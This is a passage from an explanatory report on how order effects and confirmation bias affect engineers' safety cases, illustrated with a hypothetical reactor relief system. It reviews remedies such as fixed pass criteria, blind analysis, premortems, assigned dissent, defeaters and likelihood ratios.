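Practice with feedback does not seem to eliminate recency bias either. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, had 40 students use a simulated naval radar to decide whether approaching aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each student saw two clues, the aircraft's route and its reply to a radio call, and learned after each decision whether it was right. After 50 rounds, the students had learned many of the underlying probabilities, but they still rated an aircraft as friendlier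 when the reassuring clue came second. Order also affected some of their decisions during the 50 rounds, not only their ratings. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) bases its conclusion on three later experiments with a similar task.

Explaining the task to people does not remove recency bias. Participants in the 1993 experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* still showed significant recency despite training to help them understand the task. This suggests that changing how evaluators receive the evidence is more likely to reduce the bias than trying to change the evaluators.

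### From auditors to engineers

In the second German experiment, as in a safety case review, a professional reads a long file that somebody else assembled, finds conflicting evidence, and has to reach one judgement. The effect also appears among students, tax professionals and readers of research findings, so there is little reason to think engineers are immune.

The size of the effect is harder to generalise from auditors to engineers. An engineer can put both pressure traces into the vent calculation and see whether one vent width explains them, whereas an auditor has no equation for whether a steel company will survive. Order should have less influence where a calculation settles the matter than in the judgements around the calculation, such as whether a test was representative or a sensor was faulty.

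Engineers also have months to return to old evidence, while the auditors had a single session. The extra time could weaken recency bias, or it could strengthen it if the March test has faded from memory and everybody discussed the September test last week.

The largest difference is that none of these experiments asked people to judge something they had built. The auditors had no stake in the steel company, and the researchers chose the evidence they saw. Koch and colleagues note that they studied how auditors process information, not how they search for it. Builders do both, and they can run another test after a bad result and stop after a good one, which puts good news last far more often than chance would. In an audit experiment, good evidence comes last only for the half of participants whom the researchers assign to that order.

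### Previous inspections and near misses

Field evidence suggests that a recent case can affect the next judgement even when the two are unrelated. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations if the previous place they had visited had done badly or had got worse since its last inspection. The inspectors seem to have stayed more vigilant after these visits. A contrast effect would have led them to cite fewer violations, because an ordinary kitchen would look good after a filthy one.

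Ibanez and Toffel treat the extra citations as real violations that inspectors would otherwise have left unreported. If they are right, the main concern is that inspectors miss violations after a clean inspection. A safety reviewer who has just approved three sound designs may similarly be too relaxed with the reactor's safety case. Her manager could ask her to read a case with known faults first, though this should be tested on engineers before anyone assumes it works.

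Near misses are a different problem, because the latest event is relevant but people misread it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had participants rate the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager's decisions were the same in every version of the story, and only the outcome changed. Participants rated a manager whose mission escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission simply succeeded, and well above one whose mission failed. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not.

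Suppose a runaway reaction occurs at a sister plant with the same relief system. The pressure peaks at 5.7 bar and the vessel holds, but the operators had accidentally underfilled it. With a normal fill the pressure would probably have been higher, perhaps above the 6-bar limit, so the event should lower the builders' confidence in the system. They could wrongly add it to their safety case as the system's most recent success.

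### When new evidence deserves more weight

Correcting for recency bias must not stop a team from giving the latest evidence more weight when it has a good reason, such as a change to the system like a wider vent, conditions closer to real use, or a better measurement. The team can check its reasoning by imagining that the results had arrived in the opposite order. If it would then have reached a different conclusion, someone should be able to name the physical or practical difference that justifies the extra weight.

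When a change does make old evidence obsolete, that applies to the old successes as well as the old failures. Suppose the plant has tested 40 of the reactor's bursting discs, and 27 of the first 30 burst at the right pressure, as did all of the last 10. If nothing changed, the best simple estimate of the discs' reliability is 37 out of 40, or about 93 per cent. If the supplier changed its manufacturing process before the last 10, the team can fairly set aside the three failures, but it must also set aside the 27 successes. That leaves ten tests of the new disc, which are weak evidence because discs that worked only 74 per cent of the time would still pass ten tests in a row about one time in twenty.

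Builders may be tempted to drop only the old failures because the disc has improved, while still describing it as a product with years of testing behind it. The team can prevent this by writing down which earlier tests still apply after each change, before anyone looks at whether those tests passed.

New operating experience also has to involve the part of the system that the claim is about. Two thousand uneventful batches of resin would provide a good deal of evidence about the cooling system, but very little about the relief system if the disc never had to burst.

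### Fixing the pass criteria before the test

The most direct way to keep the latest result from getting special treatment is to decide beforehand what each result will mean. Before the reactor team runs a test, it can write down the recipe and fill level, the pressure that counts as a pass, and the faults that would make the test invalid. It should also decide how many times to repeat the test and how to combine the results.

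The number of repeats matters more than it may seem. In the earlier example of a harsh test, an adequate relief system passed 90 times in 100 and an inadequate one 20 times in 100, and the designers began 70 per cent sure that theirs was adequate. Suppose they test up to three times, stopping at the first pass. If the tests are independent, how confident a reader should be depends heavily on how much she knows about the way the testing was done.

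| What the reader knows | Justified confidence |
|---|---|
| The team ran one test, and the system passed | 91 per cent |
| The team would have tested up to three times, and the system passed at some point | 83 per cent |
| The system failed twice and then passed | 14 per cent |

A safety case that reports only that the system "passed its most recent test" can make the system look safe when the team may have just kept testing until it passed. Setting the number of tests in advance and reporting every result removes this problem, even if the team is still hoping for a pass.

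The criteria should include a prediction as well as a limit, so that the team is less likely to read a near miss as a success. Suppose the vent calculation predicts a peak of 4 bar and the test reaches 5.7, which is still under the vessel's limit. A team that wrote down only the limit would record a pass, even though the calculation was wrong. If the team had also written "between 3.5 and 4.5 bar", it would have to explain the difference and might discover the froth.

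Builders can do all of this themselves, and they know best what a meaningful prediction would be. They also have the most reason to loosen a criterion after a disappointing result. Giving a dated copy of the criteria to someone outside the team makes it harder to loosen them quietly. The builders can still choose easy criteria, such as a test on a half-full vessel, so an outsider helps more by commenting on the criteria before the test than by checking compliance afterwards.

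### Hiding results while people make choices about them

After a test, analysts still make many decisions that affect the result, such as how to filter noise from the pressure signal, which readings to exclude and how to scale up from a small vessel to a large one. In blind analysis, they make these decisions before they can see which answer each choice would favour. Particle physicists often add a secret number to their data, or hide the part that matters most, until they have settled on a method.

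Adding a secret number to the readings would not work well at the reactor. The disc bursts at 3 bar, which shows up on the trace as a sudden change, so any competent engineer could work out the number. It would be easier to divide the work. One engineer uses the sensor's calibration record to decide whether the sensor was working, without seeing the pressure trace. If she finds no fault, the team cannot blame the sensor for the spike above 6 bar, and if she does find one, they must discard the trace even if it looks good.

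The team that built the system can arrange this as long as one member has not yet seen the data. However, its members already know the order in which they ran the tests, while outside reviewers do not. A coordinator can remove the dates from test reports, record which version of the system each one describes, and give different reviewers the reports in different orders. In the belief-adjustment example, a reviewer who reads the good result last reaches 0.58 and one who reads it first reaches 0.42, so the average returns to 0.50. The coordinator could also tell from a large gap between the two groups that order was affecting the review.

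### Estimating privately before reading the conclusion

Safety cases usually open with their conclusion, so a reviewer reads it before she sees the evidence. Suppose the authors' confidence is 0.9 and the reviewer starts from that figure. Under the belief-adjustment model, the two conflicting tests would bring her to 0.56 or 0.72, depending on their order. If she had started undecided at 0.5, she would have ended at 0.42 or 0.58. Starting from the authors' figure therefore raises her final belief by 0.14 in either order.

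That might be reasonable if the authors knew something that the tests did not show. But if they based their 90 per cent on the same two tests, the reviewer is counting those tests twice. She can avoid this by reading the evidence and writing down her own estimate, with her reasons, before she reads the conclusion. If her estimate differs from theirs, she has a specific disagreement to investigate, and the experiments with swapped arguments suggest that people examine an argument harder when they disagree with it.

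Private estimates are even more useful when several people make them. In the study by Hoffman and colleagues, the students who saw both medical results together were almost exactly right on average, but their individual estimates ranged from 8 to 90 per cent, so relying on just one of them could have given a very wrong answer. If the group had discussed the question first, the most senior or talkative member might have pulled the others towards a bad number. Collecting estimates before discussion keeps the disagreement visible and lets the errors partly cancel.

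The builders cannot read their own safety case without knowing its conclusion, so this form of the method needs someone new. But they can write separate estimates before each test and again before they meet to discuss the result. These estimates will show whether the team already agreed before the meeting or came to agree because of it. Averaging them won't correct a shared blind spot, which is an error that several people make because they hold the same assumption. If every designer assumes that only gas will leave the vessel, ten private estimates will all be too high, and their close agreement will look like a reason for confidence.

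## Arguing the opposite, premortems and assigned dissent

Private estimates reveal disagreements a team already has, but they do little for a team in which everyone believes the vent is wide enough. Somebody then has to create the disagreement. A structured challenge is a set procedure that makes people look for reasons a safety claim may be false. The simplest takes one engineer a few minutes, and the most elaborate needs two groups with rival plans. Builders can run almost all of these exercises without outside help, but in most of the experiments, people judged plans that somebody else had made.

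### Considering the opposite

An engineer who has blamed a faulty sensor for a pressure spike above 6 bar can ask herself whether she would have doubted the same sensor if it had shown a safe 4 bar. If not, she writes down reasons the spike might be real, and then reconsiders how much weight to give the test. Psychologists call this considering the opposite.

Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran one experiment in which people judged new evidence on a social issue and another in which they tested an impression of someone's personality. Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite, either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. This corrected bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. An instruction to be fair probably achieves little because it gives people nothing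 new to do. Most already think they are being fair, much like the agents in the price experiments, who badly underestimated their own bias.

Arguing the opposite can help experts too. A number seen before making an estimate tends to pull the estimate towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that, in a real-world setting, the number influenced experts less if they listed arguments against it. A reviewer who has already seen the authors' 90 per cent could list reasons why the figure is too high before she settles on her own. If 90 per cent is right, though, her list may push her away from the correct answer.

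People who judge evidence about their own opinions are somewhat like builders judging their own system, but they have not designed anything and their jobs don't depend on the answer. The exercise is also limited because the engineer can list only the reasons that occur to her, and she alone decides how seriously to take them.

### The premortem

A premortem turns the same idea into a team exercise. Klein (2003), in *The Pre‐Mortem*, sets aside about an hour for a team that already knows the plan. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees a "complete, total, embarrassing disaster", but not its cause. Collins, in *The premortem*, takes the remaining steps from an article that Klein published in 2007:

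1. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or for political reasons.
2. Starting with the project manager, they take turns to read out one reason each until the list is complete.
3. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Because the leader has announced the failure as a fact, nobody has to argue that it is likely, and a designer can mention a private worry without seeming disloyal. Klein's example comes from a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to know of a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.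 The team was judging its own work, and the premortem brought out something that some members already knew. However, Klein is a leading advocate of the method, and Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin.

According to Collins, the 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen, but nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. If the reactor's designers listed 13 objections instead of 10, we therefore wouldn't know whether the extra three were sound. Klein's 2007 article cites the study for a stronger version of this well-known figure, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

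Later experiments tested the premortem itself, but several measured only confidence. Collins describes one by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. Their confidence recovered when they went on to think of solutions, and the premortem group's recovered most. Since nobody knew how good the plan was, the experiment can't show whether the students were closer to the truth before or after. The recovery is a particular concern for builders, because a team that answers all its own objections may end up as confident as before and may now also believe that the design has survived a serious challenge.

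Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan for getting people to change their passwords after a security breach. A premortem lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working in a group did not detectably change confidence. That sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but a designer with no team could reasonably try the exercise alone.

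The best evidence that premortems find real problems comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that previously exploded only on contact. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible.

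The scenario came from a real case, so the panel could also check whether teams foresaw the rare, serious problems that people had missed at the time. Premortem teams did better on this measure too, and it is much closer to a count of real flaws than a drop in confidence is. But 101 people make at most 25 teams of that size, and all of them judged a plan the researchers gave them.

In *Problems with Premortems* (2021), Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer studied how people judge their own prospects. Across three main studies and a pilot, 2,345 participants predicted basketball or football results, set themselves health goals, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Participants who imagined failing became less confident than those who imagined succeeding. They also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. The exercise did not affect whether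 they acted to improve their results.

Luck does decide many matches, so some of those explanations may have been correct. But the pattern is worrying for a team reviewing its own design. The reactor's designers might list bad discs from the supplier and careless operators, but leave out their own choice of vent. Some of those outside causes would be genuine hazards, but the team's own decisions would still get too little scrutiny, even though everyone left the meeting less confident.

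### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

A manager can assign someone to argue against the proposal instead of asking everyone to imagine a failure. In devil's advocacy, the builders present their plan and its assumptions, the advocate attacks them, and the builders revise or defend the plan. An advocate who writes out a full argument with evidence produces a counter-case. In dialectical inquiry, a second group prepares a different plan based on opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate which assumptions to accept. Cosier considers the need for an alternative plan the fundamental difference between the methods, and suggests that teams may get the benefits without one.

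For the reactor, a devil's advocate would only need to show that the evidence does not support the present vent. Dialectical inquiry would require the second group to design another relief system, which is much more work but could reveal more. If the designers had listed "only gas leaves the vessel" among their assumptions, the second group would have to design a vent for a mixture of gas and liquid, and would therefore consider froth from the start. But the list would not prompt them to challenge an assumption that nobody had noticed.

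Researchers often compare both methods with a third, in which staff experts analyse a problem and decision-makers start from the experts' proposals. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* calls this third method the expert approach and describes a typical experiment, in which participants developed strategies for a company in a written case. A reader of a safety case is in a similar position to the decision-makers in the expert approach, since she starts from the builders' analysis and conclusion.

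Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, conclude from past research that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improve group performance compared with the expert approach. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared the two methods with ordinary consensus. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their members did on average. That is a fairly low standard, because a group could meet it just by adopting its best member's answer, but the consensus groups, which worked much like an ordinary project meeting, did not meet it.

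It is less clear which of the two methods works better. Cosier refers to studies in which devil's advocacy may have worked better. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with business students and experienced managers playing a management game, and favours dialectical inquiry for long-term planning. Participants were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with devil's advocacy or consensus, contrary to earlier experiments. Players in a management game do at least judge plans for a company they are running themselves, but they have not spent years on those plans and have little to lose if they do badly.

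Most teams will probably choose between the methods based on how much time each takes. A devil's advocate needs a few days with the safety case and access to the test records. A second relief design could take months, so it makes sense only for the parts of a system where a hidden assumption would do the most damage.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that role-played dissent works less well than sincere dissent. One plausible reason is that colleagues know the devil's advocate was assigned the role, so they can listen politely and carry on. The advocate may also stop once she has said enough to fulfil the role, whereas someone who believes the vent is too narrow is likely to keep asking about it.

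Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in an experiment with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. After finding out which option each person preferred, they formed groups of three in which either all members preferred the same option or one disagreed with the other two. They also varied whether groups used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from favouring information that supported the option they already preferred. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, perhaps because people who hear a colleague sincerely disagree become less sure of themselves and look harder at the other side.

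This suggests that a manager should look for someone with real doubts before assigning the role, though assigned dissent may still be better than none. If one designer privately puts the chance that the relief system is adequate at 60 per cent and the rest say 90, the manager should ask that designer to lead the challenge. Rotating the role would be fairer but would often give it to someone who has no doubts.

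A team of builders resembles the groups in which everyone agreed, because people who thought the design was a mistake may have lost the argument years ago or moved to another project. An engineer who once proposed a wider vent, and still thinks it was the better choice, could be a more useful critic than a neutral colleague. But she would also be attached to her own proposal, so someone else should decide whether her objections are sound.

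Assigned dissent may also become sincere. An engineer who spends a fortnight building the argument against the relief system might come to doubt it, just as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments came to favour the side they argued for. If so, the exercise could reduce the advocate's bias more than her audience's, and a team could benefit from having several people prepare the criticism. This is an inference from experiments about prices and would need testing on engineers.

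### Training people to look for contrary evidence

Training would be more convenient than these exercises if people applied its lessons to every later decision. Early attempts at such training had little success. But in *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) reported two experiments in which playing a computer game or watching an instructional video once produced medium to large reductions in several biases, including confirmation bias.

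Kahneman and others doubted that such training would help people who had no reminder that bias was at issue. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this with graduate business students at HEC Paris. The students spent 80 to 100 minutes playing a detective game about a missing neighbour, making decisions that tend to bring out bias. After each level they received practice problems and feedback on their mistakes. In one type of problem, they had to find out whether honey was the reason a cake had turned out well. The right test is to bake the cake again without honey and change nothing else.

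In a separate class, with no mention of the game, students worked through a business case that closely follows the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after taking off in cold weather. Each student played the leader of a motor-racing team and had to choose between racing and withdrawing at a high cost. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures, and another showed races without failures. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

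Among 290 students, 72.2 per cent of those who had not yet done the training wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent, still a majority, of those who had. The 2019 article gives the reduction as 29 per cent, but the raw percentages give about 19 per cent, which is also the figure in the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's website.

The students' written reasons suggest how the training worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than the others did (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but they did not give significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. The training may therefore have made them less inclined to collect favourable arguments but no better at spotting the danger. Sellier and colleagues caution that the students may have written these reasons to justify a decision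 they had already made.

Two other reasons for caution are that the students chose their own training sessions, so the more careful ones may have signed up earlier, and that the trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. But the effect remained when the researchers allowed for that score and for grades. It also appeared among the 50 students who played the game within a day before or after the case.

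The other problem is that withdrawing was the right answer for everybody, so training that only made people more cautious would have produced the same improvement. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were less confident, but that their lower confidence did not explain their choices. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing would have tested this more directly. The distinction matters in safety review because a reviewer who has only become more cautious will reject sound designs as well as bad ones.

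The benefit seems to last at least some weeks. Students who trained 43 to 52 days before the case did not do significantly worse than those who trained within the previous 11 days, and *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* cites studies that observed improvements up to three months after training. A relief system can take years to design, so builders would probably need refresher sessions. They would also be judging their own design, whereas the students had no history with the racing team. The students had all the relevant data in front of them, but at the reactor, the data equivalent to the second graph may have to come from a test that nobody has run.

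### A premortem by the reactor's designers

Suppose the reactor's designers hold a premortem before they submit their safety case. The leader tells everyone to imagine that it is two years later and the vessel has burst during a runaway reaction, then gives them ten minutes to write down why. The table shows some reasons they might give.

| Reason for the failure | Why a designer thinks of it | What the team does next |
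|---|---|---|
| Someone had closed the valve below the bursting disc | She remembers a vague line in the operating instructions | Fits a lock that keeps the valve open |
| Operators added a double dose of catalyst while the stirrer was off | He knows that nobody has tested this combination | Runs the test |
| The March result of 7 bar was right | She never understood why the September test went better | Investigates the difference |
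| Resin had hardened in the vent pipe | He saw deposits in the pilot plant | Adds a regular inspection |
| The vent was too narrow | She has a general worry about the design | Repeats the vent calculation |

The first four alone would justify the hour. For each, at least one designer already knew something relevant but had not mentioned it or had not seen its importance. An outside reviewer with only the safety case might have missed the deposits in the pilot plant and the confusion over the valve. The builders' knowledge is an advantage here, and the premortem gives them a reason to use it.

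The last objection is correct, but the team is likely to dismiss it. They repeat the calculation, still assuming that only gas leaves the vessel, and record the objection as resolved. They can now write in the safety case that they considered an undersized vent and ruled it out, which makes a reader less likely to question the vent's size. The new test with a double dose of catalyst could still expose the problem, but only if someone happens to fill the vessel high enough.

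A better follow-up would be to ask the designers to assume that every calculation is correct and the vessel burst anyway, so that they have to look for a cause in the assumptions behind the calculations. The leader could also ask each person for at least one reason that involves a decision the team made, to counter the tendency to blame suppliers and operators. Both changes take almost no extra effort, but they are untested suggestions. A HAZOP, in which a team applies fixed guide words to each part of the plant, gives people more prompts than a blank sheet of paper. But if none of the designers has seen a mixture like this one froth, they may still have nothing to write down, so they should invite a chemist who has.

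## Doubts and counter-arguments written into the safety case

Objections raised in a premortem are easy to lose after the meeting, so engineers can write each one into the safety case, next to the claim it challenges, and leave it there until someone answers it. They call such an objection a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Defeaters are partly a response to critics who think a document written to prove safety misleads both its authors and its readers.

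### Whether arguing for safety invites bias

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson objects that people can construct an argument for the safety of any system, even an unsafe one. People who set out to prove a system safe will concentrate on evidence that it is, and they can always produce some. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of such an argument.

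Leveson would rather start from the ways a system could become unsafe. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method she developed, analysts list the limits a system must stay within and then look for events that would break them. She reports that an assessment of a new missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment were delayed for six months. The result is impressive, though she is describing her own method.

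Several engineers disagreed with her on a mailing list in early 2014. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, accepted that people who write safety cases start out intending to show that a system is safe, but argued that they can claim only what the evidence supports. White had once set out to argue that an emergency door release made a passenger train safer, because an accident inquiry had recommended fitting one. But the evidence showed that the device increased overall risk and that it would be better to remove or disable it. An author could have ignored this evidence, but White thought an engineer could ignore a bad test result just as easily under any other kind of regulation, and called both dishonest.

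The door release shows that evidence can overturn the claim an author meant to make, but not how often authors fail to collect such evidence. The bias is usually unintentional, so honesty alone does not prevent it.

Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway's environmental control system, agreed with Leveson about the bias but thought it could arise wherever a developer chooses which facts a regulator sees. In *NYTimes*, a thread that began with a newspaper article on chemical safety, Leveson (2014) replied that a developer who must follow a set process can't choose what to tell the regulator or leave out negative evidence.

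She is partly right. If a regulation required the reactor's designers to test the vessel at its highest permitted fill level, they would have to run the test that exposes the froth, whatever result they expected. But they would still decide whether to believe the pressure sensor, and whoever wrote the regulation would have to know that full vessels can froth. Chambers added that beautiful records of a review or test often have no bearing on how effective it was.

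Peter Ladkin, who works closely with safety assessors, doubted that the format makes any difference to them. Some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment to both aviation authorities and safety case assessors, and he had noticed no difference in how assessors approach the two. His impression comes from about a dozen colleagues at most, and it concerns people who judge the document, whereas Leveson's objection starts with the people who write it. She also worries about the readers. As Andrew Rae summarised her view in another message in *NYTimes* (2014), regulators who read an argument for safety may adopt the writers' way of thinking when they should be opposing them.

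A contributor to *Measurement + Control*, a thread on the same list, thought that writing down the reasons for believing a system is safe should help to counter the bias. But the contributor added that so many teams had applied the standards retrospectively that it was becoming hard to answer Leveson by saying that they were simply doing it wrong.

All of this is experience and opinion, and it is compatible with both views. Setting out to argue that a system is safe need not do much harm if the authors must also look for contrary evidence and record what they find. Good intentions will not ensure that they do this, so the procedure has to require it.

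### Asking engineers to argue that the system is unsafe

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system for cars, trains and medical devices, and Chris Hobbs works on its safety certification. Like many companies, QNX drew its safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that breaks the top claim into smaller claims and links each to its evidence.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports an experiment on whether notation influences how people structure their arguments. He later cited it as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. A change in an argument's structure would not by itself mean that engineers had found more flaws.

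His company's later experience is more informative. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), he explains that QNX prepared six safety cases for the operating system between 2010 and 2016, each in two versions. One version used GSN because external auditors expected it. The other was meant to convince QNX's own safety engineers and used a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram in which the probability of each claim depends on the probabilities of the claims and evidence below it. Both versions argued that the system was safe. All six safety cases satisfied the auditors.

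For its 2018 certification, QNX switched to eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Chuck Weinstock and a colleague developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers list every reason they can think of why the system might be unsafe or the argument might fail, then try to eliminate each one. Hobbs describes three kinds of doubt, shown here with examples from the reactor.

| Kind of doubt | What may be wrong | Example |
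|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The March test peaked at 7 bar, so the vessel can exceed its limit |
| Undermining | The evidence | The sensor in the September test may have read too low |
| Undercutting | The link between them | The September reading was right, but the vessel was only half full |

QNX's engineers found more than 20 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. They fixed some immediately. Others needed changes to working practices, and for these QNX sent 13 requests to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland, explaining how it would fix each problem.

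One of the problems concerned an automatic check for programming errors, whose results programmers had to publish whenever they submitted a change for review. For the earlier safety cases, somebody had always asked whether they did so, and both the programmers and a random sample of reviews indicated that they did. In 2018, somebody instead asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when the programmers had not followed the process. Some of them then said that when a reviewer asked for corrections, people did not always publish new results with the corrected code. They had worried about this for some time but had thought it too minor to report.

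This is better evidence than a longer list of doubts, because the company confirmed the problems and acted on them. But Hobbs was writing about his own company, some of the problems were trivial, and QNX did not prepare a 2018 safety case by the old method for comparison. Engineers who examine a familiar product in any new way may notice something new. In the example of the automatic check, though, the new question is the most likely explanation, since programmers had given a reassuring answer to the old one.

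The QNX engineers were also judging their own product, unlike most participants in debiasing experiments. The method worked partly because somebody already knew about the problem and needed a reason to mention it, like the silent team member in Klein's premortem. At the reactor, the method, like a premortem, would probably reveal the deposits in the pilot plant's vent pipe but not the froth.

In *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, an episode of the Embedded podcast, Hobbs recommends that teams agree on the argument before they look for evidence. He shows the bare argument to everyone who must accept the safety case and asks whether it would convince them if the evidence existed. They often ask for more. Like setting the pass criteria before a test, this stops the builders from designing the argument around whichever results turned out well.

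### Closing a defeater or accepting it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a framework in which the search for defeaters continues throughout the design. They consider outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that these reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and count doubts about the evidence as undercutting.

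Bloomfield and Rushby look for defeaters mainly by asking whether each step of the argument is deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. Suppose the reactor's designers argue that the relief system copes with lost cooling, with a stopped stirrer and with a double dose of catalyst, and therefore with every credible runaway. This step is deductive only if they add a fourth claim, that no other fault is credible. Once written down, that claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can challenge it. If the team has no evidence yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a placeholder claim that something is missing, so that nobody forgets the gap.

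The vent calculation also needs an extra claim, that only gas leaves the vessel. Designers may not write this assumption down if they don't notice they are making it. A reader is more likely to find it by asking what else must be true for the calculation to predict the pressure than by only checking the arithmetic.

A team can deal with a defeater in three ways:

- It can show that the defeater is wrong. If the calibration record proves that the September sensor was accurate, that doubt disappears.
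- It can change the system or the safety case. The designers could fit a wider vent, or limit their claim to batches that fill no more than half the vessel.
- It can accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Scaling up from a small test vessel always adds some error, for example, and the team might decide that the gap between a predicted 4 bar and the 6-bar limit is large enough to cover it.

Assurance 2.0 allows a residual doubt only if people know about it, have examined it and have consciously decided to accept it. The case must also leave no credible doubt that would change its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case that meets this standard indefeasible. The term is slightly too strong, because a team can examine only the doubts that somebody has thought of.

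Sometimes a defeater shows that a claim is too vague. In one example, an analyst supports a claim about reliability by stating that a system "passed N tests", which could be true even if it had also failed many times. The analyst therefore replaces this with a stricter statement that the system met N demands in a row without failing and that nobody observed any other failures. The reactor team's report of its most recent test needs the same correction.

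### How strongly a result supports a claim

Bloomfield and Rushby also want builders to ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Let C be the claim that the relief system is adequate, and E the evidence that it passed a test. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is in each case:

likelihood ratio = P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

P(E|C) is the probability of a pass if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of a pass if it is false. As with the gentle and harsh tests earlier, multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds.

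Suppose the designers start with a belief of 0.8 that their system is adequate, which is odds of 4 to 1. An adequate system would pass the test with probability 0.95, and an inadequate one with probability 0.6. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, which raises them to 6.3 to 1 and the designers' belief to 0.86. If an inadequate system would pass with probability 0.05, a pass would multiply the odds by 19 and raise their belief to 0.99.

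| Chance of a pass if the claim is true | Chance of a pass if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass, starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The third test gives no evidence either way, and a pass on the fourth should make designers slightly less confident. Designers who look only at the first column will miss this and think all four tests are equally good, because each result is what they would expect from a safe system. People can show confirmation bias in this way without inventing or hiding anything. They check whether the evidence fits their claim, but not whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well.

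Hobbs demonstrates this with a number puzzle. He shows an audience the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks them to find the rule behind it by suggesting further numbers. People usually try 12, 14 and 16, hear that all three are allowed, and announce that the rule is even numbers. The real rule is that each number must be larger than the one before. Both rules allow 12, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the guess can't distinguish them. Eventually somebody tries 137 to be difficult, and learning that it is allowed rules out even numbers.

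Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team whose software decides whether each test result is correct. The team validated this software on the previous version of the system, so somebody should ask whether the requirements have changed since then. If they have, the old validation doesn't show how the software handles the new ones. The reactor team would have made the same mistake if it had checked its vent calculation only against an older resin that does not froth.

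Several measures turn the two probabilities into a score. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure divides the difference between the probabilities by their sum, which gives 0.90 for the test with a ratio of 19 and 0.23 for the test with a ratio of 1.6. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings of low, medium and high to exact figures, because they expect most of the benefit to come from thinking about the second probability at all.

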